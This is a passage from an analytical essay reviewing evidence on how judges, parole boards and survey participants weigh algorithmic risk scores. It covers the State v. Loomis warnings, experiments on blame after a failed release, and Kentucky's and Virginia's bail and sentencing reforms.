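Mok and colleagues also argue that bias made the gap larger. Among participants who saw biased assessments, ratings fell further after the first error when the assessor was a model, by an extra 0.71 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.43 for fairness. Among those who saw unbiased assessments, the extra drop ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across the four ratings and was never significant. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gap can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two gaps aren't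 detectably different. With about 45 people in each of the four conditions, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between the gaps could easily be chance.

Participants' written comments showed the same pattern. Among comments the researchers could classify, 24 percent of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9 percent of those about the analyst. Two people who had seen the analyst wrongly reject every creditworthy woman still described the analyst as fair.

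It's unclear how often judges would experience anything like this. Mok and colleagues' participants saw every mistake within minutes, and all the mistakes were too harsh. A court can't see most mistakes of that kind, because when a judge detains someone over a high score, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. The mistakes a court does see are mostly low scores for people whom the judge released and who then reoffended.

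### Unfair but still usable

Mok and colleagues measured how people perceived a model in lending and did not test how much weight people give to advice in sentencing. Participants never made a loan decision or revised an estimate of their own, so the experiment can't show whether those who found the model unfair would have used its numbers less.

Someone who noticed the pattern in the biased version could have given the assessor the lowest possible rating for fairness and still followed it completely for men, while ignoring it for women. Similarly, a judge who believes that a tool overstates one group's risk by 10 points can subtract 10 points and use the result. Unfairness of this kind makes a score less useful only if the reader can't tell where the error is or how large it is.

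A score can also seem unfair because of the facts it uses, even if those facts make it more accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recounts that Loomis, whose COMPAS score a judge had considered at sentencing, argued that it was wrong to sentence him on the basis of his sex. Both sides appeared to accept that men reoffend more often on average, but they disagreed about whether a court could use that fact. The justices allowed it, reasoning that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women.

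Some questions in fairness surveys ask about letting an assessor make the decision rather than about using its score. The largest gap in Mok and colleagues' final ratings was on whether participants' bank should employ the assessor to approve and reject applicants. A person can object to an algorithm making the decision and still want to read its estimate. Professionals in the reoffending experiments sometimes criticized algorithms in writing after adopting their forecasts.

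### The warnings in State v. Loomis

The State accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

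Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Besides his objection about sex, he argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The justices rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the tool. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe a sentence to give. They may consider it when deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, but it can't be the determining factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

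These rules are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who concludes that someone can't live safely in the community has often, in effect, decided to incarcerate him.

The ruling also requires a written notice in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. The notice must state the limits on use, and it should give five cautions:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates its scores.
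- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores classify too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
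- The developers intended COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices wanted the cautions to help judges "better assess the weight" a score deserves, partly so that judges would not give it too much. They were relying on the perceived-accuracy explanation, since they expected judges who knew more about the score's flaws to adjust how much they used it.

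The cautions give judges little help with the size of that adjustment because none includes an accuracy figure. A judge who gives the score a weight of 0.3 can't tell from the notice whether to lower that to 0.25 or to zero. The notice also covers only the tool. Elsewhere in the ruling, the justices caution against conclusions about human nature that merely "seem to be intuitively correct", but the presentence report needn't carry a similar notice about the probation officer's impressions. A judge who reads warnings only about the tool may conclude that the officer's impressions are more reliable.

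Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction doesn't correspond to any particular weight of advice, since a judge who moves a third of the way toward a score could say she considered it or relied on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that her colleagues had refused a brief from the developer, even though few people at the hearing could explain how COMPAS worked.

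The ruling offers no good evidence of how much the score mattered to Loomis's sentence. The trial judge later stated that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, which amounts to claiming that the presence effect was zero. The justices concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may be right, but he had already seen the score, so he couldn't test what he would have done without it.

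### Testing the warnings

Critics doubted from the start that warnings would work. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the US privacy organization EPIC, quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings experimentally in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. According to Max Planck Law's summary, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the researchers recruited 878 lay people in the United States with jury experience and used fifty past cases with known two-year reoffending outcomes. Participants estimated the likelihood of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail. The experiment varied the warnings about machine advice to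 test whether people use a score differently after they learn about its flaws. It did not vary the name of the advice's source, so it does not measure a label effect or a presence effect.

The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried several variations.

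| Variation | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially none |
| Added information about the low accuracy of machine predictions | Essentially none |
| No initial decision before seeing the prediction | None detected |
| More cases of violent crime | None detected |
| Feedback, and payment for correct answers | Small and only weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less |

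In the third variation, participants saw the prediction before deciding anything, and the warnings still made no detectable difference. This rules out the simple explanation that people's reluctance to change an answer they had already given hid the warnings' effect.

More likely, the estimates moved too little to cross most participants' cutoffs for bail, which can also happen with a source label.

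Participants may even have been reasonable not to rely on the tool less when told how often it was wrong. People have no reason to use a tool less if they are wrong more often than it is, as participants were in the earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

The graphical warnings made participants less willing to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth. The Wisconsin justices wanted judges to give the score appropriate weight, which may be more or less than they would otherwise give it. A warning that makes people reject good advice does not meet that standard.

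The 878 participants are presumably the total across all the variations, so the null result for any one variation comes from a smaller group and could miss a modest effect. The participants were also lay people deciding on bail, whereas the ruling concerns judges passing sentence. A judge must justify a sentence in public and may face an appeal, so the notice could change what she writes about a score, or how carefully she reads it, in ways an online experiment wouldn't detect.

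### How much these beliefs explain

Perceived accuracy is a plausible explanation for much of the label effect on forecasts. When people have no record of a source's performance, they seem to assume that an algorithm is more accurate than other lay people, and they give its numbers more weight. Their confidence ratings, choices and revised estimates are all consistent with this. The evidence for this explanation is weaker when the human source is a judge, because no experiment on risk scores has measured both how accurate people expect each source to be and how much weight they give it.

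Perceived accuracy explains decisions less easily than estimates. The Wisconsin warnings changed estimates without detectably changing bail decisions. Perceived accuracy also doesn't easily explain why professionals choosing a sentence followed prosecutors and probation officers most closely.

The evidence that perceived fairness affects the use of a score is weaker still. Mok and colleagues show that a label can change fairness ratings, but not that those ratings affect how people use the score. To test this, a study would need to ask people to rate the accuracy and fairness of the same labeled risk score, then measure how far their own estimates move toward it. If people who rated the score equally accurate gave it the same weight regardless of how fair they thought it was, perceived fairness would matter mainly for public acceptance of the tool. Judges may also care about who will be blamed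 if a decision goes wrong, which accuracy and fairness ratings would not measure.

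## Blame when the decision goes wrong

A judge may follow a risk score she doubts because she can point to it if the person she released commits a new crime. If some sources protect her from blame more than others, the named source could change her decision without changing her view of the risk. The main experiment found that scores don't protect judges from public blame, and that the public blames judges about equally whichever source advised them. But judges fear blame for releases, and some use scores to justify unpopular decisions, so those who expect protection could still be influenced by it.

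### Surden's argument

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2019), the law professor Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can cite a seemingly precise prediction that the judge disregarded. Surden concludes that she is safer going along with the tool, because she can then cite the score as her justification. He objects that this moves accountability away from the judge and toward the system and the private companies that build many of these tools.

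The argument implies that when a release goes wrong, people will blame the judge less if she followed the source's advice than if she decided alone, and more if she overrode it.

Unlike perceived accuracy, cover from blame can change a judge's decision without changing her estimate of the risk. Suppose a failed release brings a judge 10 units of trouble and detaining someone brings her 3. She can then expect less trouble from releasing anyone whose risk is below 3/10, or 30 percent. If a recommendation to release reduces the trouble from a failure to 8 units, her cutoff rises to 3/8, or about 38 percent. If overriding a recommendation to detain raises that trouble to 12 units, her cutoff falls to 3/12, or 25 percent. She would release a defendant whose risk she puts at 33 percent only if the official advice was to release him. An experiment that measured only changes in her risk estimate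 would miss this effect.

Cover from blame can produce a label effect only if it also depends on the source. Surden emphasizes the precision of a score, which implies that an algorithm protects a judge better than a probation officer's opinion does. The reverse is also plausible, since an officer is a person who can share the blame.

Protection from blame is unlikely to explain the label effects in the survey experiments on forecasts and sentences. Participants knew that nobody would hold them responsible for a real crime, although some of the lawyers and police may have carried over habits from work. In a real court, protection from blame could add a label effect that those experiments could not have detected.

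### A fatal crash after probation

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested both predictions on the American public. Respondents read about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge grants probation, and the defendant then causes another drunk-driving crash that kills a pedestrian.

The judge either decides alone or has advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice recommends either probation, which the judge accepts, or imprisonment, which the judge rejects. This makes seven versions. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. An increase of 9 percent therefore means 9 percent of the whole scale, or about 0.8 points on the original scale.

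Study 1 pooled two samples of 923 and 1,842 usable responses. Study 2 had 1,423 usable responses and did not include the probation officer.

| Comparison | Surden's argument implies | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge followed the algorithm, or decided alone | Less blame for following | About 9% more | More, but not significant |
| Judge overrode the algorithm, or decided alone | More blame for overriding | About 6% more | More, but not significant |
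| Judge overrode the algorithm, or followed it | More blame for overriding | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Advice came from the algorithm, or from the officer | Larger effects for the algorithm | No significant difference | Not tested |

In Study 1, following the algorithm had the opposite effect from what Surden's argument implies. Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

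Blame rose at least as much when the judge followed the advice as when the judge overrode it, so the increase after an override does not clearly support the other prediction. Respondents seem to have reacted to the judge receiving any advice. The wording may also explain part of the increase, because the versions with advice differed from the version without it in other ways. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the answers.

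The comparison between overriding and following avoids most of that problem and is closer to a judge's real situation. Once a court has adopted a tool, the judge can't choose to decide without it, but she may be blamed more for a failed release if the tool had advised against it. The published effect sizes imply that blame ratings had a standard deviation of about 32 percent of the scale. If the researchers divided respondents evenly, each version had about 395 people, and a difference between any two versions has a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points. Overriding the algorithm produced about 3 points less blame than following it, so overriding is unlikely to have added more than a point or two.

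The evidence on source labels is less precise. Across the six versions with advice, the increase in blame ranged from 5.3 percent, when the judge followed both sources, to 9 percent, when the judge followed the algorithm alone. That 3.7-point gap is within the margin of error, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of 7 or 8 points. The experiment found no label effect on blame, but it could have missed a small one. Ozer and colleagues had predicted that an algorithm and a trained official would protect a judge about equally. Neither protected the judge, but blame increased by similar amounts with each.

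In the published summary of the vignettes, each source recommended probation or imprisonment without giving the judge a risk score. Surden's argument depends partly on the apparent precision of a number, so a vignette in which the algorithm estimated the risk at 82 percent would test it more fully.

The effects were also small in practical terms. None of the versions with advice made respondents in Study 1 less likely to say they would vote for the judge, and an elected judge probably cares more about votes than about blame ratings. But survey respondents read a short, neutral account, while voters may see a campaign advertisement that mentions only that the judge overrode the risk score.

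### Trust in experts and giving up one's own judgment

Some voters may react as Surden expects even though the average results do not show it. In Study 2, Ozer and colleagues measured how much respondents trusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge decided alone, trust in experts made almost no difference to blame. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the most trusting respondents blamed the judge about 33 percent more than the least trusting did. Only respondents with the highest trust, a minority of the sample, blamed this judge more than a judge who decided alone. The others may have thought a judge who ignored an expert source was doing the job properly.

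When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting respondents assigned about 17 percent less blame, but the trend within that group wasn't statistically significant. In Study 1, respondents who trusted algorithms more also tended to forgive a judge for following one, but the confidence interval just included zero. Both results leave open the possibility that following an algorithm protects judges from blame in places where most voters trust experts or algorithms. Political views may matter too, since stronger Republicans in Study 1 reacted more harshly to a judge who had used the algorithm, whether the judge followed or overrode it.

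Study 2 also tested two reasons why advice might increase blame. One was that people expect a judge advised by an algorithm to get the answer right, and so feel let down by a mistake. The data did not support this. Respondents with higher expectations blamed the judge more, but following the algorithm did not raise expectations, and expectations were lower when the judge overrode it.

The other reason was that people think judges who follow an algorithm have given up their own judgment. Respondents said whose evaluation the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. Those who read that the judge followed the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have been more involved, and people who said this assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about 66 percent of the effect of following the algorithm on blame.

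The 66 percent figure should be treated with some caution. The part of the effect that runs through this belief is 1.7 percent of the scale, which implies a total effect of about 2.6 percent, which is not distinguishable from zero. Respondents also answered these questions after learning about the death. Someone already angry with the judge might say that the judge should have thought harder, in which case the blame caused the belief. Ozer and colleagues warn that the result is not very robust.

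If the belief does matter, a decider label could remove some of the protection from blame that a source label gives judges. An official assurance that the judge makes the final decision would make it harder for the judge to blame the tool after a failed release. No experiment seems to have tested this.

### What judges expect

Ozer and colleagues measured how much the public blames a judge after a decision goes wrong. But a judge decides based on the blame she expects, and she could easily be wrong about it. If she is attacked after following a tool, she can't tell whether the attacks would have been worse without it, so she has little chance to correct a mistaken belief.

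The best evidence on judges' own thinking comes from interviews. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large US criminal courts. Several said they feared news coverage. Judges in one county had a rule named after the local newspaper, which one defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow" for today's decision. Another judge said a judge's worst nightmare is releasing someone who then hurts somebody.

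The interviews contain less direct evidence that judges expect a score to protect them. The clearest example is a judge Esthappan calls Hall, who said that when a victim wants a defendant locked up, he sometimes uses the risk assessment "as a justification" for not doing so. This is protection in a broad sense, but Hall was describing how he explains an unpopular decision when he makes it. He didn't say that the score would protect him if the defendant reoffended. Esthappan's conclusion that judges can shift accountability to the tool is an interpretation of the interviews and of about 50 hours of observation in one of the courts.

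Judges also used the scores selectively. Many hearings began with a statement that the judge's decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was politically inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and gave another reason. Esthappan saw one judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score and detain the defendant because he had been carrying an extended gun magazine. According to Esthappan, overriding a score to be harsher does not hurt judges politically.

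That asymmetry limits how much cover can encourage judges to follow lenient recommendations. In the numerical example, a recommendation to release reduced the judge's penalty for a failure from 10 to 8, but detention never exposes the judge to a failure, so a frightened judge may still prefer to detain. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied judges' responses to risk tools in two states, raise the possibility that a required risk score could give judges "political cover" for leniency. They also report that the median judge in Kentucky overrode the official default of release without money bail for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants, so any cover this provided often wasn't enough. It may still have had some effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that reduced liability explains why Kentucky judges became more lenient after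 the state introduced the default.

Albright also collects anecdotes that fit both of Surden's predictions. During recent bail reforms in New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed someone, critics called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Neither case is a close match, because the New York judges were citing a legal requirement, which they had much less freedom to ignore than a score, and the Milwaukee official was a prosecutor. The Milwaukee case does show that critics will use an overridden risk assessment against an official, even if the average survey respondent doesn't care.

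Many overrides have explanations unrelated to blame. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA in three US cities. The judges mostly said they overrode the tool because it leaves out factors such as a defendant's mental health, the presence of a weapon or a victim's fear in a domestic violence case. Those who liked the tool best tended to see it as confirming what they had already decided. However, the interviews were about risk and racial bias, and judges may not volunteer that they worry about their reputations. Pruss (2023) found through interviews that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing risk tool, largely for organizational reasons, so they evidently didn't think it offered enough protection from blame to be worth using.

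The available evidence on parole boards is more about the consequences of a bad release than about what members expect. Arnold Ventures' *Parole board members weigh in on how to address the community supervision crisis* describes what happened in Alabama after the parole board released a man who went on to kill three people. The legislature gave the governor more control over the board. The board released about one in three prisoners who came before it in 2019, and one in ten in a later year. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but a board member who saw this would have good reason to fear the next failure. The pressure in Alabama also came from politicians, and a survey of the public doesn't measure their reactions.

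None of this evidence shows that judges or board members expect one named source to protect them from blame better than another. Researchers could ask these officials to read Ozer and colleagues' drunk-driving case and predict how much the public would blame the judge under each label. Comparing their predictions with the public's actual ratings would show whether they overestimate the protection. The same officials could then decide a similar case, with half of them told that a newspaper would report the outcome. If the label affected their decisions more when they expected publicity, while their risk estimates stayed the same, that would be good evidence that they were seeking protection from blame.

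## Evidence from courts and parole boards

Judges respond to official text attached to a risk score, but they also override it often, usually for reasons that have little to do with who produced it. Researchers do not yet know whether judges respond to the name of the source. They have studied risk tools in use in Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania and have run a randomized trial of the PSA, but they did not present the same score under two different names in any of these settings. The closest case is Kentucky, where the legislature attached a recommendation to a score that judges could already hear.

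### A new recommendation for an old score

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's booking and described the defendant and the alleged crime. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail. The officer had also scored the defendant with the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. The officer told the judge the resulting risk level but not the score (low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 or more).

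A single point can move someone from moderate to high risk, as the points table in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) shows. Suppose a man has another case pending (7 points), once missed a court date (2), has a misdemeanor conviction (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). With 13 points, he is a moderate risk. If the officer can't verify that he has sufficient means of support, he gets one more point and becomes a high risk.

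On June 8, 2011, a new law took effect that recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and it did not change the questions, points or risk levels. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk." The recommendation covered 90 percent of cases, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only about a third. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4 points instead of scores below 14.

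Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered which cases reached a judge. In one comparison, she used high-risk defendants, who never received the recommendation, to estimate what would have happened without it. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a starting rate of 31 percent. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

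Her other comparison includes only people close to a cut-off, who have almost the same score but fall into different levels. The table shows how many percentage points more often the lower-risk group avoided money bail.

| Levels compared | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (around 13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (around 5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

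Before the reform, defendants just below the high-risk cut-off already avoided money bail more often than those just above it, by 6.5 percentage points. Judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for the defendants below the cut-off, who were also less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences remained after the reform added the recommendation, and the gap was then 12.7 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, a relative increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent of defendants with a risk score of 14 who avoided money bail.

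The law also made it mandatory for judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges began hearing the levels only in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points comes from the level and not from the recommendation. Albright uses the second row of the table to estimate how often judges had used the levels before the reform. People on both sides of the low-risk cut-off had the same recommendation, so the gap between them should reflect the level alone. The gap was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. On that assumption, the recommendation accounted for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent.

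The lower end of that range is less secure than it looks. If judges used the levels in a share *s* of cases before the reform, hearing "moderate" instead of "high" can have been worth at most 6.5/*s* points, so

smallest possible recommendation effect = 12.7 − 6.5/*s*

This gives 4.6 when *s* is 0.8 but about zero when *s* is 0.5. Albright treats 80 percent as exact in calculating the range, although the estimate depends on less than three months of pre-reform cases.

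A separate check makes an effect near zero unlikely. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had zero risk points. Judges hardly need a label to know that these defendants are low risk, so any change should come from the recommendation. The defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a starting rate of 66 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. I find this more convincing than the estimate at the cut-off, which also changed from a 50 percent relative increase in the paper's March 2024 draft to 40 percent in the November 2024 version.

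Kentucky therefore provides good evidence of a recommendation effect in bail decisions, which is the change in a decision when only the recommendation label differs. It doesn't provide evidence of a source-label effect, because no judge heard the same recommendation attributed to somebody else. It also isn't a clean measure of the presence effect, since most judges had the score throughout.

After the reform, defendants just inside the low-risk level were 9.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just outside it, although both groups had the same recommendation and nearly the same scores. The label "low" instead of "moderate" apparently influenced judges at least as much as a recommendation backed by state law did at the other cut-off.

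### Why the recommendation may have worked

Albright tested two explanations. If a recommendation only gives judges information about risk, it should have changed nothing in Kentucky, because judges could already hear the risk level on which it was based. If it makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, leniency should have increased specifically for the people it covered. The results fit the second prediction, and Albright concludes that recommendations can reduce judges' liability.

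The test is stronger evidence against the information explanation than for the blame explanation. Judges had to give a reason to override the recommendation, so some may have followed it to save effort. Others may have felt obliged to follow the legislature's recommendation, whether or not anyone would blame them for a failure. Like the blame explanation, both of these predict more leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for the rest.

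How much the source of the recommendation matters should depend on why judges followed it. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature. If that is why judges followed the recommendation, the same words from a pretrial officer or a software company might have had less effect, because neither can take the blame in the same way. If judges were saving effort, the source shouldn't matter. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by attributing the recommendation to the legislature in some cases and to the pretrial agency in others, but the Kentucky reform attributed it only to the legislature.

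Judicial elections are another test of whether fear of blame matters, because they raise the stakes for a judge without changing the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct changed little. This suggests that public scrutiny can change how much weight judges give a recommendation, even when its source stays the same. But judges worried about blame might detain more high-risk defendants before an election even without a recommendation, so this finding is weaker evidence of a recommendation effect than the Kentucky comparison.

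In her 2024 draft, Albright found that Black defendants benefited less from the Kentucky recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less responsive to it. She suggests that these judges may have felt it gave them less political cover. If so, the effect of an official recommendation depends on the community the judge answers to as well as on its text.

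Bail conditions can also change more than release rates do. In a 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63 to 67 percent. This small rise is compatible with a larger change in bail conditions, because many people with money bail pay it and leave jail anyway. A recommendation can spare them the payment without changing whether they are released.

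Albright describes two other studies of recommendations. Hausman (2024) found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after officials removed release recommendations from the risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) avoided this problem by studying arithmetic mistakes on sentencing guidelines worksheets. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the judge's sentence tended to move in the same direction. The mistakes work a little like random assignment, and they show that a number on an official form can influence a sentence even when the number is wrong. But the number always came from the same guidelines, so the study doesn't show whether another source would have had more or less influence.

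### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenses, the aim was to keep many low-risk people out of jail and prison. A defendant whose score falls on the low-risk side of a cut-off gets a recommendation for diversion from incarceration, which the judge may ignore.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but used a great deal of discretion. The clearest estimates of the response are in their 2019 working paper of the same title. People who only just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison as a result of their sentence than people who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of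 the people the tool recommended for diversion.

This comparison measures the combined effect of a low-risk designation and a recommendation, because a defendant just below the cut-off receives both. Albright could separate the two in Kentucky, which for a time had risk levels but no recommendations, but Virginia introduced them together.

Virginia's nearest evidence of a presence effect comes from comparing sentences before and after the state adopted the tool. Even before adoption, judges tended to give longer sentences to people with characteristics that predict reoffending. Estimates in the *Online Appendix* (2023) imply that the relationship between predicted risk and sentence length became about 24 percent steeper after adoption. The tool therefore strengthened this tendency, but the change can't be credited to the scores alone because the recommendations arrived with them.

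Total punishment barely changed. Stevenson and Doleac used about 65,000 felony cases to compare defendants who were eligible for the assessment with those who weren't, before and after its adoption. The table gives the estimates adjusted for other case characteristics.

| Outcome | Rate before adoption | Estimated change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79.1% | 1.0 point higher | 0.7 lower to 2.7 higher |
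| New felony conviction within three years | 19.2% | 0.8 points higher | 0.2 lower to 1.8 higher |

Judges seem to have given less time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores, with little effect on the total. Researchers who looked only at the incarceration rate would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The result also depended on judges' overrides. Virginia's tool could have reduced incarceration substantially if judges had followed it. In one simulation, every low-risk defendant avoids incarceration, and the incarceration rate falls by about 19 percentage points. In a more cautious simulation, low-risk defendants receive a 12-month jail term if the guidelines recommend prison and avoid incarceration only if the guidelines recommend jail. The rate then falls by about 7 percentage points.

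Many of the overrides involved young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. At the same risk score, young defendants received sentences about 23 to 25 percent shorter than older ones. According to the 2019 paper, the tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, though full compliance would have raised it by 15.

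Judges can make such overrides without doubting the prediction, so naming a different source might do little to change their decisions. Attributing the score to a respected colleague would give a judge no new reason to imprison a 19-year-old whom she considers less culpable.

Judges may also have had good reason to give the prediction itself little weight. The tool's AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning version with many more facts about each defendant, and its AUC was only 0.591. They think the figures were low partly because the defendants were similar, as all had committed low-level nonviolent offenses. In the 2019 paper, they report that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and they take this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. The abstract of the 2024 article omits this finding,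 so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenses only to authorize longer sentences for people with high scores, yet average sentences for sex offenses fell after its adoption. Sentences just above the relevant cut-off were 34 percent longer. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have acted as a political shield, allowing judges to be lenient with people they would otherwise have been afraid to release. They also consider whether judges had learned that sex offenders were less dangerous than they thought, but the tool ranked people without giving any probability of reoffending. The shield explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of average sentences before and after one reform, and the data don't show whether a low rating from a probation officer would have protected judges equally well.

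### A score that judges never saw

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool had even less influence than Virginia's, most likely because of how the state delivered it. The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which courts began using in July 2020, scores people from 0 to 18 based on facts such as age and prior convictions, then classifies them as low, typical or high risk. After years of public criticism, the state's Sentencing Commission decided to show judges neither the score nor the category. Judges see only a small text box that reads "Additional Information" if the person is at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise.

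The words "Additional Information" are advice to the judge to order a presentence report, which is meant to help identify people suited to an alternative to prison. But the same words appear for the safest defendants and the most dangerous ones, so a judge who reads them can tell that the defendant's risk is unusual but not whether it is high or low.

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and Commission staff. Some of the judges called the tool "worthless" or "a non-thing", and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized it. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms can't explain why judges ignored it and points instead to the way the courts and the Commission operate:

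- Counties differ in how often judges order presentence reports and in what those reports contain.
- The Commission removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including the score, before judges ever used it.
- Information about the tool did not reach judges effectively.

The Commission's own early analysis also found no impact on sentencing. The interviews probably overstate how much judges knew about the tool. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and she expects they were more familiar with risk assessment than their colleagues.

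Pruss's interviews help to explain why judges don't use a tool, but they don't identify a presence effect, a recommendation effect or a source-label effect. They do suggest that a label can influence only judges who pay attention to the text box beside it. The survey experiments can't show how often judges would leave a label unread in court, because every participant had the score and its label on the screen and had to answer a question about it.

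Pretrial officers can also override a risk tool's advice before a recommendation reaches a judge. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, traces these decisions to personal, professional and organizational pressures. The resulting recommendation is partly the officer's, even if the form still lists the tool as the source. A study that used court records to compare "algorithm" cases with "officer" cases could therefore assign some decisions to the wrong source.

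### Forecasts for a parole board

Pennsylvania's parole board has made more use of risk predictions than the state's sentencing judges have. Richard Berk's 2017 article, *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism*, examined what happened when the board began receiving machine-learning forecasts of rearrest. In something close to a natural experiment, Berk compared prisoners for whom the board had forecasts with similar prisoners for whom it did not.

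The forecasts apparently changed which prisoners the board released but not the overall release rate. The forecasts distinguished violent from nonviolent rearrest, and Berk concluded that this distinction influenced the board's decisions. Rearrests seem to have fallen for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

This is evidence of a presence effect. As in Virginia, the total stayed the same while the mix changed, although Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable fall in reoffending there. One possible reason for the difference is that the sentencing court has already largely decided what punishment is deserved, so parole board members may have fewer reasons to set a prediction aside. But the tools and the prisoners also differed, and no one has tested this explanation.

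Board members received either machine-learning forecasts or no forecasts, never the same forecasts under a psychologist's name, so the study can't show how the board regarded the source. A board's vote also doesn't show which members changed their minds. If one member followed the forecast and persuaded another, the forecast would have changed two votes but directly influenced only one person.

### What a randomized trial can detect

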